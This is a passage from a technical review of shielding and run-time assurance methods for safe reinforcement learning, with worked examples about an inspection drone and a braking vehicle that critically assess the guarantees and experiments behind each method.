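Dividing the mission limit among the decisions makes records unnecessary. In Goodall and Belardinelli's method, each step has its own threshold, and the thresholds add up to no more than the mission limit. If an action exceeds its threshold, a backup policy trained only for safety acts instead. By their theorem, this method keeps the mission limit if the backup policy would keep it when acting alone from the start.

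Even if the backup policy alone meets the limit, the shielded agent may exceed it. Suppose the limit is 0.01 over 100 decisions, and take-off has an unavoidable risk of 0.009. If the shield lets each of the other 99 decisions add 0.0001, the total is almost 0.019. The engineer should therefore subtract the unavoidable risk from the limit first and divide only the remainder among the other decisions.

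Equal shares are also wasteful, because decisions in open air use almost none of theirs. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest keeping a running balance instead, and subtracting only the immediate risk of a violation at each step. This is more flexible, but the mission's total risk can exceed the starting balance. Suppose the balance is 0.01, and an action leads half the time to a narrow gap with an unavoidable risk of 0.018 and half the time to open air. The average risk is 0.009, so the shield allows the action. The step itself carries no risk, so the balance stays at 0.01. A drone that reaches open air can then use all of it, which brings the mission risk to 0.5 × 0.018 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.014.

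Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this by making the agent divide its budget among the possible next states before it acts. The shares, weighted by the probability of each state, must add up to no more than the current budget. Each share must also cover the lowest achievable risk in its state. If the narrow gap gets 0.018, open air can get only 0.002. They prove that any policy following these rules stays within the mission limit during and after training.

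This also avoids the problem of the two winds, because the agent must specify in advance what it would do in each. It can assign a budget of 1 to the east wind and 0 to the west wind, which averages 0.5, and the shield then allows the shortcut only in the east wind.

The method stayed within limits ranging from 0.001 to 0.05 in simulated tasks, including a version of Pacman with more than 100,000 states. However, the agent has to learn how to divide its budget as well as how to act. Goodall and Belardinelli compared the method with their own simpler shield on four tasks, and the shield earned more reward on all four. On one task, the shield's measured safety was 0.951, below the required 0.96, though the difference was within the stated margin of error.

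### PROSH and budgets for expected cost

PROSH (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) needs no model of the environment. It adds the remaining risk budget to the state, but defines that budget as an expected cost, as in a constrained MDP, instead of a probability. A neural network called the backup critic learns to estimate the lowest expected future cost after each action.

At each step:

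1. The agent proposes a probability for each action and assigns each one a budget, which the shield raises to the critic's estimate if it is lower.
2. If the average of these budgets fits within the remaining budget, the shield leaves the probabilities unchanged.
3. If it does not fit, the shield shifts probability towards the action with the lowest estimated cost until it does.
4. After the action, the software updates the remaining budget, using the critic's estimate for the new state.

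Suppose the drone has a budget of 0.02 left and proposes a close pass with an expected cost of 0.05, while the safest action has an expected cost of 0.01. Ignoring discounting, the shield picks the close pass with probability 0.25 and the safest action with probability 0.75, because 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.02, the remaining budget. If the budget is below the lowest estimated cost, the shield always picks the safest action.

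PROSH therefore keeps the policy safe in expectation, but a single action can still be dangerous. If the policy randomly selects the close pass, the expected cost is the full 0.05. An engineer may prefer a shield that always blocks actions that could kill someone.

The guarantee also depends on the critic's accuracy. If Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action, the expected cost can exceed the starting budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for costs. In the experiments γ was 0.995, so the excess can be 400 times the error. An error of 0.01 permits an excess of 4, compared with cost limits of 5 or 10. Testing a sample of states cannot establish the largest error, which is likely to occur after rare faults, where the critic has had the least data. Setting the starting budget below the limit leaves room for the error, but choosing a large enough margin requires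 a bound on that error.

In six simulated tasks, PROSH usually stayed within its cost limit, even during training. It did so throughout on two running tasks and after a few steps on two circling tasks. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues classed PROSH as unsafe on a task where a small robot had to reach a goal among hazards, though it was much safer than every other method except one that earned almost no reward. The results come from only three training runs per task. Their proof that the shielded policies can achieve the best reward covers only deterministic environments, so it doesn't cover random gusts and faults.

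### Experiments on a slippery cliff

Pranger and Könighofer tested absolute thresholds in MiniGridSafe, their set of small grid worlds with random movement and opponents. In the slippery-cliff world, an agent has to reach a goal without sliding into lava. On a slippery tile, it has a 10 percent chance of sliding in the direction the tile slopes. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for touching lava. The second world, described above, has a patrolling opponent. The researchers averaged five training runs for each setting.

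| Environment | Threshold | Violations with the shield | Violations without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery cliff | 0.01 | A small number | Continued throughout training |
| Slippery cliff | 0.001 | A small number | Continued throughout training |
| Opponent on patrol | 0 | Agent persistently avoided capture | Captures rose steadily |

On the cliff, the shield kept the agent some distance from the lava, and the agent earned high rewards early in training. The unshielded agent also ended up with a reasonable reward but was still falling into the lava.

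Thresholds above 0 can be expected to allow a few violations. The thresholds apply to single actions, so the results do not establish a limit for a whole run. With a threshold of 0, the shield allows only actions that are certain to be safe in the model, as a worst-case shield does. That worked in the second world because the agent could always evade the opponent. On the cliff, a threshold of 0 would rule out any route with a slight chance of sliding into lava. The software generated the shield's model directly from each grid world, so the model matched the world exactly, which a model of a real drone would not do.

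### A threshold for each service level

Each service level needs its own threshold, because faults change both the risks and the number of decisions. The engineer can start with a limit for the whole mission, such as 0.001, and divide it among the levels. This table does so for the bridge drone, with illustrative numbers and at most one visit to each level:

| | Level 1: full inspection | Level 2: slow inspection | Level 3: landing |
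|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach it | All | 5% | All |
| Risk limit once there | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| Share of the mission limit | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| Decisions | 8,400 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Equal share per decision | 0.00000005 | 0.000003 | 0.0000003 |

Level 2 can have a limit ten times looser than the others because few missions reach it. But anyone near the bridge during a degraded mission faces that higher risk, so the engineer should also set a maximum for each level that does not depend on how rarely missions reach it. If the fault rate turns out to be 10 percent instead of 5, level 2 will use 0.0004 of the mission limit and the total will rise to 0.0012.

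The drone can also move back and forth between levels 1 and 2. If the software granted a new budget of 0.004 each time the drone entered level 2, five visits could add up to a risk of 0.02. The remaining budget should therefore carry over when the drone changes level.

### When every action exceeds the threshold

Suppose the drone is holding at three cells, which a risk threshold of 0.001 allows. A motor fault then makes it more vulnerable to wind, so that a gust overpowers it in 10 percent of steps. Retreating now has a risk of 0.0014, holding 0.012 and approaching 0.11, so every action exceeds the threshold.

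TempestPy would allow only "retreat", which has the lowest risk. This is sensible here because holding would be nine times as dangerous. Raising the threshold until some action passes would be a mistake, because the higher threshold would also apply in states where safer actions are available. The software should also raise an alarm, switch to a lower service level and subtract the extra risk from the mission budget.

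Exceeding the threshold in this way does not necessarily break the mission limit. If the fault occurs with the drone at three cells on one flight in 1,000, the retreat adds only about 0.0000014 to the average mission risk. The engineer can account for this in advance by including the fault and its probability in the model used at level 1. The shield will then keep the drone further from the girder if the added risk is too high.

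## Keep the shield valid when the model is uncertain or observations fail

Every shield described so far relies on a model of the system, and degradation changes the system. A worn motor makes gusts more dangerous and a failed sensor hides the drone's position, but a shield computed for a healthy drone accounts for neither. The guarantees an engineer can still make depend on what is now unknown: the probabilities, the dynamics as a whole, the present state, or the time of the change.

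### When the probabilities are estimates

The probabilistic shield for the bridge drone assumed that a gust pushes it towards the girder in exactly 1 percent of steps. In practice, somebody has to estimate that figure from data. A robust MDP replaces each exact probability with a set of possible values, usually an interval. The shield then calculates risk as if an opponent chose the worst values in the set 𝒫:

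risk(s, a) = max over P in 𝒫 of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′).

For example, a manoeuvre might have an estimated 10 percent chance of taking the drone into a narrow gap, and otherwise take it into open air. The lowest achievable risk is 0.06 in the gap and 0.002 in open air. Using the estimate, the manoeuvre's risk is 0.1 × 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.0078, which fits a budget of 0.01. But if the data show only that the chance of entering the gap is between 5 and 15 percent, the worst-case risk is 0.15 × 0.06 + 0.85 × 0.002 = 0.0107, which exceeds the budget, so the shield blocks the manoeuvre.

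Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build such a model from samples. For each state and action, they run a simulator many times and count how often each next state follows. A standard formula, the Clopper-Pearson interval, turns each count into an interval that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. The agent then divides a risk budget among the possible next states, and the shield weights the shares by the worst values in the intervals instead of by exact probabilities. If the true probabilities lie in the intervals, every policy the shield allows stays within the risk limit during and after training.

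The next table applies the formula to the drone's gusts. It gives 95 percent intervals and the shortest distance at which a shield with a threshold of 0.001 per action would let the drone hover.

| Steps observed | Gusts observed | Interval for the gust probability | Closest permitted hover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 to 52% | Nowhere |
| 10 | 0 | 0 to 31% | 10 cells |
| 100 | 1 | 0.03 to 5.4% | 4 cells |
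| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 to 1.8% | 3 cells |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8 to 1.2% | 3 cells |

After five steps, the data cannot rule out that gusts occur in more than half of all steps, and at that rate even a drone that always retreats would eventually hit the girder. After 1,000 steps, the drone can hover as close as it could if the engineer knew the exact probability. A shield built on the raw estimate can instead be too permissive. About nine times in ten, ten steps pass without a gust, so the estimate is zero and the shield would let the drone hover right beside the girder.

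Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found the same pattern on six simulated tasks, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. With few samples, their shield kept the agent well within the safety limit, but the agent earned low rewards. As the samples increased, rewards approached those earned under a shield with a fully known model. Under a shield based on raw estimates, the agent often earned more but frequently broke the limit at small and moderate sample sizes. On a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit.

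The proof is better evidence of safety than the measurements are. The researchers trained each agent three times and tested it on only 15 episodes each time, and even 45 episodes without a violation cannot rule out a violation rate of 6 percent. Four of the six tasks also allowed violations in up to half of all episodes.

### What the confidence level covers

The experiments used an overall confidence of 95 percent. On average, at most one in 20 shields built this way from separate samples would rely on a model that excludes the true probabilities, and that shield would have no guarantee. This is weak assurance for a mission limit of 0.001, so an assessor should ask for a much higher confidence.

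Higher confidence requires surprisingly few extra samples. The allowed error is shared among all the intervals in the model, and one of the test grids, with 225 cells and five actions, has up to 253,125 possible transitions. Each interval can therefore have an error probability of only about 0.0000002. For an outcome that never occurs in N samples, the upper end of the interval is then roughly 16/N, compared with 3.7/N for a single interval at 95 percent, so the engineer needs about 4.4 times as many samples to get the same width.

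Transitions that never appear in the data are a harder problem, because no number of samples can prove that one is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the engineer knows the transition graph, which lists the possible next states for each action, or that every transition that exists has some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1 percent, about 370 identical outcomes are enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that no other outcome exists, while a minimum of 0.001 percent requires about 370,000. A fault rarer than the assumed minimum can be missing from the model without affecting the calculations.

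The samples also have to represent the real drone, including any faults it develops. At 20,000 samples for each state and action, the grid with 225 cells needs 22.5 million steps, which have to come from a simulator because nobody can repeatedly place a real drone with a failing motor one metre from a girder. The intervals cover the error from limited sampling, but not the difference between the simulator and the drone or a fault that occurs later. If a worn motor lets gusts overpower the drone in 10 percent of steps, an interval of 0.5 to 1.8 percent from healthy flights is wrong. The engineer needs separate samples and intervals for each fault, or one interval wide enough for all of them.

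### Estimating the probabilities during exploration

Adaptive probabilistic shielding does not need the separate sampling stage. The engineer supplies the transition graph, and the software estimates its probabilities while the agent explores. This suits a machine when its possible outcomes are well understood but the wind or wear it will face is not. Because the graph is known, the method does not have to assume a minimum transition probability.

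During the first few flights, there is hardly any data, so the software can either use wide intervals, which permit very few actions, or raw estimates, which provide no safety guarantee. The shield also blocks actions that look risky, so the software can't collect the data that would show some of them are safe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues mention an earlier shield for interval models that gradually expanded the set of permitted actions in each state and was safe but more restrictive than necessary.

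Each update to the model also adds a chance of error. To be 95 percent sure that 100 successive models are all correct, the engineer needs about 99.95 percent confidence in each. If the real probabilities change, old samples no longer describe the current system, but discarding them widens the intervals again just after a fault.

### When the dynamics are unknown

RECREG, the method by Goodall and Belardinelli that replaces risky actions with those of a backup policy, can work with or without a model. The task policy and the backup policy learn side by side, and the software checks each proposed action by estimating the risk if the backup policy takes over immediately afterwards. It can make this estimate in three ways, and the guarantee begins at a different time for each:

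- In exact mode, the engineer supplies the transition probabilities. The software computes the safest policy and the permitted actions before training, so the guarantee holds from the first step.
- In model-based mode, the software estimates the probabilities by counting transitions. The guarantee begins once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough.
- In model-free mode, the software learns the risk of each action directly from experience. The guarantee holds only in the limit of endless training.

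"Often enough" means a number of visits proportional to (H/ε)² × |S| × log(|A||S|/δ). Here H is the number of steps the check looks ahead, ε is the permitted error in the risk, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the chance that the estimates are wrong. With 225 states, five actions, a horizon of 10 steps, an error of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2.3 billion visits to each combination of state and action, leaving out a constant factor. At ten decisions a second, visiting a single combination that many times would take seven years. The agent would have to make all these visits, including those next to the girder, before the shield's guarantee applied.

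The model-free proof shows that the check almost certainly stops making mistakes after some finite time, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. But that time is random, and the method gives no way to tell when it has passed, so an assessor can't accept the proof as a guarantee for a machine that is about to fly.

The results reflect these differences. Goodall and Belardinelli tested the two learned modes on nine small simulated tasks and averaged the last 100 training episodes over ten runs. Each mode missed the required safety probability on four of the nine tasks, usually by one or two percentage points. The largest miss was on a small version of Pacman with a required probability of 0.99:

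| Method | Probability of a safe episode | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mode | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Model-based mode | 0.984 | 0.063 |
| Model-free mode | 0.894 | 0.912 |
| Ordinary learning without a shield | 0.396 | 0.989 |

Both learned modes were far safer than running without a shield, but the model-free agent still committed violations at about ten times the permitted rate. The model-based agent avoided most violations by achieving almost nothing.

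A version for camera images uses a neural network trained to predict what happens next. Before each action, it simulates 512 possible futures and switches to the backup policy if too many end in a violation. In one robot-navigation task, this cut the violation rate from 0.056 to 0.005 but also lowered the reward from 22.2 to 17.3. The guarantee would require an accurate network and, by the bound in the paper's proof, about 106,000 simulated futures per decision to achieve the stated error and confidence.

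*Safe Reinforcement Learning In Black-Box Environments Via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) presents ADVICE, a shield that compares proposed actions with past examples rather than calculating risk. The agent first acts without protection for roughly 500 to 1,000 episodes while ADVICE records pairs of state and action. ADVICE labels a pair unsafe if it led straight to a failure, and safe if it led straight to success or came at the start of an episode. It leaves out the rest. A neural network learns to place pairs with the same label close together, and the shield then classifies each new proposal by its nearest neighbours. If the agent's recent safety record worsens, the shield becomes more cautious.

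Bethell and colleagues report about half as many violations during training as with competing methods, and their approach needs no model and no separate cost signal. But it relies on a classifier with no bound on its error rate. The classifier's labels also start too late. If the bridge drone crashes because it turned back with too little battery, only the last step is labelled unsafe, even though the fatal decision came many steps earlier. For a machine that can be wrecked, the unprotected episodes limit the method to simulation.

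### When readings are missing

A sensing fault can hide the current state even when the model is correct. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues handle this by tracking every state compatible with the observations and actions so far. After each action, the software lists every state that could follow from a state in the set, then removes those that could not have produced the new observation. The shield permits an action only if every set that could result is safe. A set is safe if some sequence of choices can meet the requirement whichever state in the set is the true one.

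Carr and colleagues' method needs no probabilities because it relies on a result by Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2021). According to that result, if some policy is certain to satisfy the requirement for one assignment of probabilities to the states in a set, a suitable policy exists for every other assignment to the same states. If the requirement is to avoid particular states, the model must include every transition that can happen, but it may also include some that cannot.

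The battery example shows what uncertainty costs. In the worst-case model, the drone needs 2 units of energy for each cell of distance from base, and each step uses 1 or 2 units. The drone is three cells out, and its gauge has become imprecise:

| Possible battery levels | Move outward | Hover | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 9 or 10 | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
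| 7 to 10 | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| 5 to 10 | Blocked | Blocked | Not certain to be safe |

Each wider range leaves one fewer permitted action, because an action has to be safe for the lowest level in the range. In the last row the drone may already be outside the safe set, so nothing can guarantee its return.

A gauge that stops working has the same effect over time. If the last reading was 10 units and the drone hovers for two steps, the level is between 6 and 8 units, so the shield permits only the return flight. In calm air the drone would have 8 units, enough to hover once more, but the shield has no reading to confirm this.

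A set can also be unsafe even when every state in it is safe on its own. For example, the drone may be one cell from a girder, but its sensors cannot show whether the girder is on the left or the right. Each sideways move is then safe in only one of the two cases. The shield has to keep the drone out of such situations in advance, so the engineer cannot simply compute a shield for full observation and then choose actions that every state in the set permits. This takes considerably more computation, because a model with only 20 states has about a million possible sets.

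Carr and colleagues report that agents in their simulated grid worlds explored safely only with a shield, which also often made them learn faster. Giving an agent the set of possible states without a shield helped less and did not prevent unsafe choices. Agents kept most of the benefit when the shield was gradually switched off after training. Switching it off may suit tasks in which a violation is merely unfortunate, but it removes the safety guarantee.

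False readings are more dangerous than missing ones. If the drone's range finder sticks at five metres and the model describes only a working sensor, the software will remove the true state from the set of possible states, because a working sensor would have given a different reading. The engineer has to include sensor faults in the model, so that the set covers both a working sensor with the drone five metres away and a stuck sensor with the drone anywhere it could have reached. This makes the set so large that the shield may permit almost no actions. A small test movement can shrink it, since a working sensor's reading should change when the drone backs away by a metre.

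### When readings are late

A late reading accurately describes an earlier state, so the shield can start from that state and work forwards through the actions it has sent since, listing every state the system could now be in. It then applies the same rule as for missing readings.

In the battery example, a drone three cells out needs at least 8 units to be allowed to hover. If the gauge reading is two steps old and the drone has hovered since, it may have used 4 units, so the shield must require a reading of at least 12. Each further step of delay adds 2 units to the requirement.

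Delayed commands need similar treatment. If a command takes two steps to reach the motors, the shield cannot cancel the two commands already sent, so it has to check the new command in every state those two could lead to.

An engineer can compute one shield for the longest delay that the specification allows. This shield is simple to verify, but it is as cautious as the longest delay requires even when readings are recent. If each reading has a time stamp and the clocks agree, the shield can use the reading's actual age instead. In both cases, the maximum delay is an assumption about the environment. A reading that arrives later should count as missing, and the drone should change to a lower service level before the set of possible states grows so large that no action is safe.

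### When the system changes abruptly

*Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) studies a shield whose model suddenly becomes wrong. A simulated robot crosses a frozen lake of 100 squares, 16 of which are holes, and the shield uses a small neural network to predict the robot's next square. After 350 episodes the ice becomes slippery, and each command moves the robot two squares instead of one.

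The method compares each prediction with the robot's actual position. If they differ, the shield also blocks every square whose distance from a hole is no greater than the prediction error. The software then collects 1,000 new samples and retrains the network. It lifts the extra restriction after 800 steps of correct predictions.

| Method | Average rate of unsafe states |
|---|---|
| No shield | 0.77% |
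| Shield that updates its model | 0.0156% |
| Shield with the added distance | 0.0018% |

The added distance cut the violation rate to about a ninth of the ordinary shield's, and 30 of the 50 trials had no violations. But in two trials, the robot kept falling into a hole after the ice returned to normal, so it never collected the data it needed to correct its model. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the lake was tiny and the robot's movements had no randomness.

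Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, adjusts the shield's threshold continuously. Each action has a cost based on how close the car comes to other vehicles, and an episode has a total budget. The threshold at each step is

(remaining budget / remaining steps) × g,

where g is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or its density changes quickly. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the threshold starts at 0.1. If the car has spent 8 by halfway, the threshold falls to 2/50 = 0.04, and in traffic with g = 0.5 it falls to 0.02. The shield replaces any action above the threshold with a less risky one.

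The study ran the same trained driving policy with and without the shield on four simulated tasks: merging, highway driving, crossing an intersection and following a racetrack. These are the average collision rates over the four tasks:

| Change in traffic conditions | Without the shield | With the shield | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 0.15% | 98% |
| Mild | 7.4% | 0.35% | 95% |
| Average | 9.8% | 1.3% | 87% |
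| High | 8.2% | 1.0% | 88% |

Overall, the shield cut collisions by 91.6 percent. But the shielded car crashed roughly seven to eight times as often under average or high change as in constant conditions, so the shield adapted only partly. In the merging task with the most change, the shield lowered the collision rate only from 2.5 to 2.0 percent.

The tables reporting these numbers give nearly identical standard deviations for collision rates and for distances between vehicles, and some values share the same digits, such as a collision rate of 0.1992 and a distance of 19.92. This looks like a transcription error, so an assessor should rerun the published code before relying on the results.

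Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the tests used few training runs and simple measures of traffic, and that simulated collision rates cannot replace validation on real vehicles. The proof that the car stays within its budget assumes that some action always meets the threshold. A car boxed in by trucks may have no such action, and the assumption gets harder to meet as the budget runs down. The threshold also covers only the immediate cost, so the car could pass every check and still reach a point from which it cannot brake in time.

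The shield also has a gap under degraded service. It responds to traffic density, which it can measure, but worn brakes do not change that density, so the threshold would not tighten until the car had already come too close to something.

### Between the change and its detection

Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues state that a shield cannot guarantee safety after a significant change until its model is up to date. The only exception is protection that the engineer built in beforehand. Their method starts widening its margin only after the first wrong prediction, and by then the robot on the slippery lake may already have fallen into a hole.

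Random faults take longer to detect. One example is the motor fault that raises the share of steps with an overpowering gust from 1 to 10 percent. A standard test raises an alarm when recent steps are 10,000 times more likely under the faulty model than under the healthy one. This limits false alarms to about one per flight, but detection takes about 64 steps on average, or 6.4 seconds. Cutting false alarms to one per 100 flights would increase the average delay to about 96 steps.

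The old shield lets the drone hover three cells from the girder throughout that time. Over 64 steps with the faulty motor, the drone has about a 46 percent chance of hitting the girder, even if it backs away after every gust. If the fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, the delay adds about 0.00046 to the mission risk, nearly half of a mission limit of 0.001. The same fault would add 0.0000014 if the drone detected it instantly and retreated.

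At six cells, the chance of a strike during those 64 steps is only about 0.08 percent, so extra distance can make up for slow detection. To find the right distance, the engineer can treat an undetected fault like a missing reading. The drone's set of possible states then includes "healthy" and "faulty but not yet detected", and the shield permits only actions that are acceptable in both. The level 1 distance in the drone's table already does this by allowing for braking that has weakened since the last test stop.

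## Provide a fallback controller and switch service levels safely

A shield can only choose among the available actions, and a fault may leave none that it can approve. The system then needs a simpler, trusted fallback controller to take over from the agent and bring the system to a safe condition. Engineers can verify this controller because its task is so limited. The hard part is handing over control early enough for the fallback to succeed.

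### The Simplex architecture

In run-time assurance, software monitors an unverified controller and overrides it when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces the approach with the rescue of an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller in this case was the pilot, but it can also be a learning agent. As with a shield, engineers can retrain the agent without verifying the override again.

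The Simplex architecture, a common form of run-time assurance, combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software during operation. The safe controller doesn't need to perform all the functions of the high-performance one (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026). For example, the bridge drone's fallback controller has to back away from the girders and land, but it doesn't have to take photographs.

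The monitor must switch to the fallback controller before a violation occurs. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not broken any limit yet but is certain to. The switch must happen while the system is still in the fallback's recoverable set, the states from which that controller can satisfy every threshold. This set may be smaller than the safe set because a simple controller can't use all of the machine's capabilities.

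The monitor must also switch early enough to allow for the time between checks. Suppose a vehicle is driving at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and its fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s². The vehicle needs 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop, so the fallback could still succeed at 24 metres. But if the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds and the agent accelerates at 3 m/s² until the next check, the vehicle will then be 22.5 metres away, travelling at 15.3 m/s, and will need 23.4 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch at about 25 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set this margin, which is to multiply the state's maximum rate of change by the time between checks.

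### Safety filters for continuous motion

A Simplex monitor hands over control completely. Some safety filters instead change the agent's command only as far as safety requires. One kind uses a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter permits an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the edge, the more slowly h may fall, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

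For the vehicle, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes a ≤ 5(h/v − 1), where a is the acceleration and v the speed. At 15 m/s it gives these limits:

| Distance to obstacle | h | Limit on acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 22.5 m | At most 2.5 m/s² |
| 37.5 m | 15 m | No acceleration |
| 30 m | 7.5 m | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or more |
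| 22.5 m | 0 m | Brake at 5 m/s² |

The filter starts to slow the vehicle well before a Simplex monitor would, but more gently. Both test whether the system can still be safe after the agent's next action. Reachability analysis and predictive filters apply the same test by looking further ahead:

| Method | Condition for letting the agent act | What the engineer must know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
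| Simplex with a precomputed set | The next state is in the fallback's recoverable set | The recoverable set | One set for all conditions is smaller than necessary |
| Control barrier function | h falls slowly enough | The equations of motion, the actuator limits and a valid h | Finding h; rapid switching near the edge |
| Reachability analysis | No state the system could reach is hazardous or beyond recovery | Bounds on disturbances and model errors | Computing time; the bounds widen at every step |
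| Predictive filter | A simulation of the action, followed by the fallback, ends in a set where the fallback can stay | A prediction model, the fallback and that set | Repeating the simulation before every action |

The microgrid's nine-minute check is a simple predictive filter. Every method in the table depends on a correct model. If worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 28 metres to stop from 15 m/s, but the barrier function above would require only 22.5 metres.

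Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) compare these methods in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* and prefer Simplex for machines with little computing power. Filters that solve an optimization problem at each step may miss a deadline, and near the edge of the safe set they can switch on and off so fast that they wear out actuators. A weighted average of the agent's and the fallback's commands is smoother but hard to verify, and if one steers left around an obstacle while the other steers right, the average can steer straight into it.

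In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and Smolka (2022) derive the switching rule automatically from the proof that the fallback controller is safe. In their microgrid experiments, this rule kept the system safe even when an attacker manipulated the neural network controlling it.

Jäger and colleagues make a precomputed recoverable set less conservative by using several fallbacks and accounting for current conditions. Their delivery robot must stay within one metre of its path. Before operation, they compute each fallback's recoverable set for many narrow ranges of path curvature. During operation, the software intersects only the sets for the curvatures the robot could meet while recovering, which leaves a larger region than intersecting all of them.

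Before each agent action, the software predicts the next state and looks for a fallback that could recover from it. If it finds one, it allows the action and stores that fallback. Otherwise, it rejects the action and hands control to the stored fallback, which can still recover because the previous check approved the robot's current state.

The robot stayed within its limit when the researchers injected faults, and each decision took at most 4.13 milliseconds. In a simulation based on the same equations as the proof, looking one step ahead was enough. For realistic dynamics, Jäger and colleagues had to find by experiment how far ahead to look, so this part of the safety margin is based on tests.

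### The condition for safe degradation

Brake strength or sensor range could replace path curvature in this method. The engineer would compute a recoverable set for each possible fault and keep the system in the intersection of these sets.

Let K₁ be the set of states that level 1 allows, and S₂ the safe set of level 2, computed for the equipment that still works after the fault. Let τ be the longest time needed to detect the fault and switch. While the fault is possible, the system must be able to reach S₂ from every state in K₁ without crossing a safety threshold, even if the fault occurs in that state and the level 1 controller keeps acting for up to τ.

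The drone three cells from base with 8 units of battery failed this test because the motor fault raised the charge it needed to 9 units. The condition also adds the physics that Knight and Strunk leave out of their proofs.

If there are several service levels, the engineer should work from the lowest upwards, first finding the safe set for landing, then the level 2 states from which the drone can still land after a further fault, and then the level 1 states from which it can reach those level 2 states. An engineer who works downwards could approve a level 1 state from which the drone survives one fault but cannot land after the next.

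### What the condition costs in full service

Suppose a vehicle takes 0.5 seconds to react to an obstacle and brakes at 5 m/s². At 15 m/s it covers 7.5 metres before braking and 22.5 metres while braking, so it needs 30 metres to stop. Its sensors normally have a much longer range, but fog or a fault can cut that range to 25 metres.

If that happens at 15 m/s, the vehicle may not see a stationary obstacle until it is 25 metres away. After the reaction time only 17.5 metres remain, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. To stop in time, its speed v must satisfy

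0.5v + v²/10 ≤ 25,

which gives about 13.5 m/s. Braking after the range has fallen may be too late, so the vehicle must already be driving at this speed while a sudden loss of range is possible. It then doesn't even need to detect the loss, because it can stop within whatever distance it still sees.

The limit reduces speed in good conditions by 10 percent, which adds 74 seconds to a ten-kilometre journey. Combined faults lower it further. If the fog also makes the road slippery and cuts braking to 4 m/s², the limit falls to 12.3 m/s.

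An earlier warning would allow a higher speed. To slow from 15 to 13.5 m/s, the vehicle needs 0.5 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds of hard braking, so a visibility sensor that reliably warns of fog 0.8 seconds ahead would permit 15 m/s. For gentle braking at 1 m/s², the warning would have to come two seconds ahead. The warning must be reliable for every fault that can shorten the range, including a broken cable, which a visibility sensor doesn't predict.

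Remembered sensor data can also serve as a warning. If the sensors saw 60 metres of clear road just before their range fell, the vehicle has 35 metres to slow down before it needs to see anything new. This works only if the vehicle notices the loss of range and nothing moves onto the road while it slows. With pedestrians nearby, 13.5 m/s is the safer choice.

### Recovery-based shielding with Gaussian processes

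All these calculations need a model of the machine. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) presents a predictive filter that learns this model during training. The filter uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict an average outcome and its uncertainty. The uncertainty grows in states far from the training data.

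The engineer supplies a simple backup policy, which steers the system towards a balanced state, and an invariant set around that state that the system never leaves under the backup policy. At each step the shield works as follows:

1. The software predicts the result of the agent's action, followed by N steps under the backup policy.
2. For each predicted step it computes an ellipsoid meant to contain the true state with probability 1 − ε_t.
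3. If every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the last lies inside the invariant set, the agent acts. Otherwise, the backup policy does.

Goodall's theorem bounds the probability of a violation over a whole run by the sum of the ε_t, provided the run starts in the invariant set. With ε_t = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, this guarantees only a 90 percent chance of a safe run. To keep the probability of a violation below 0.001 over a drone flight of 10,000 steps, ε_t would have to be 0.0000001. The calculation takes no longer for a smaller ε_t, but checking even ε_t = 0.0001 by random simulation would take about 46,000 simulated futures per decision.

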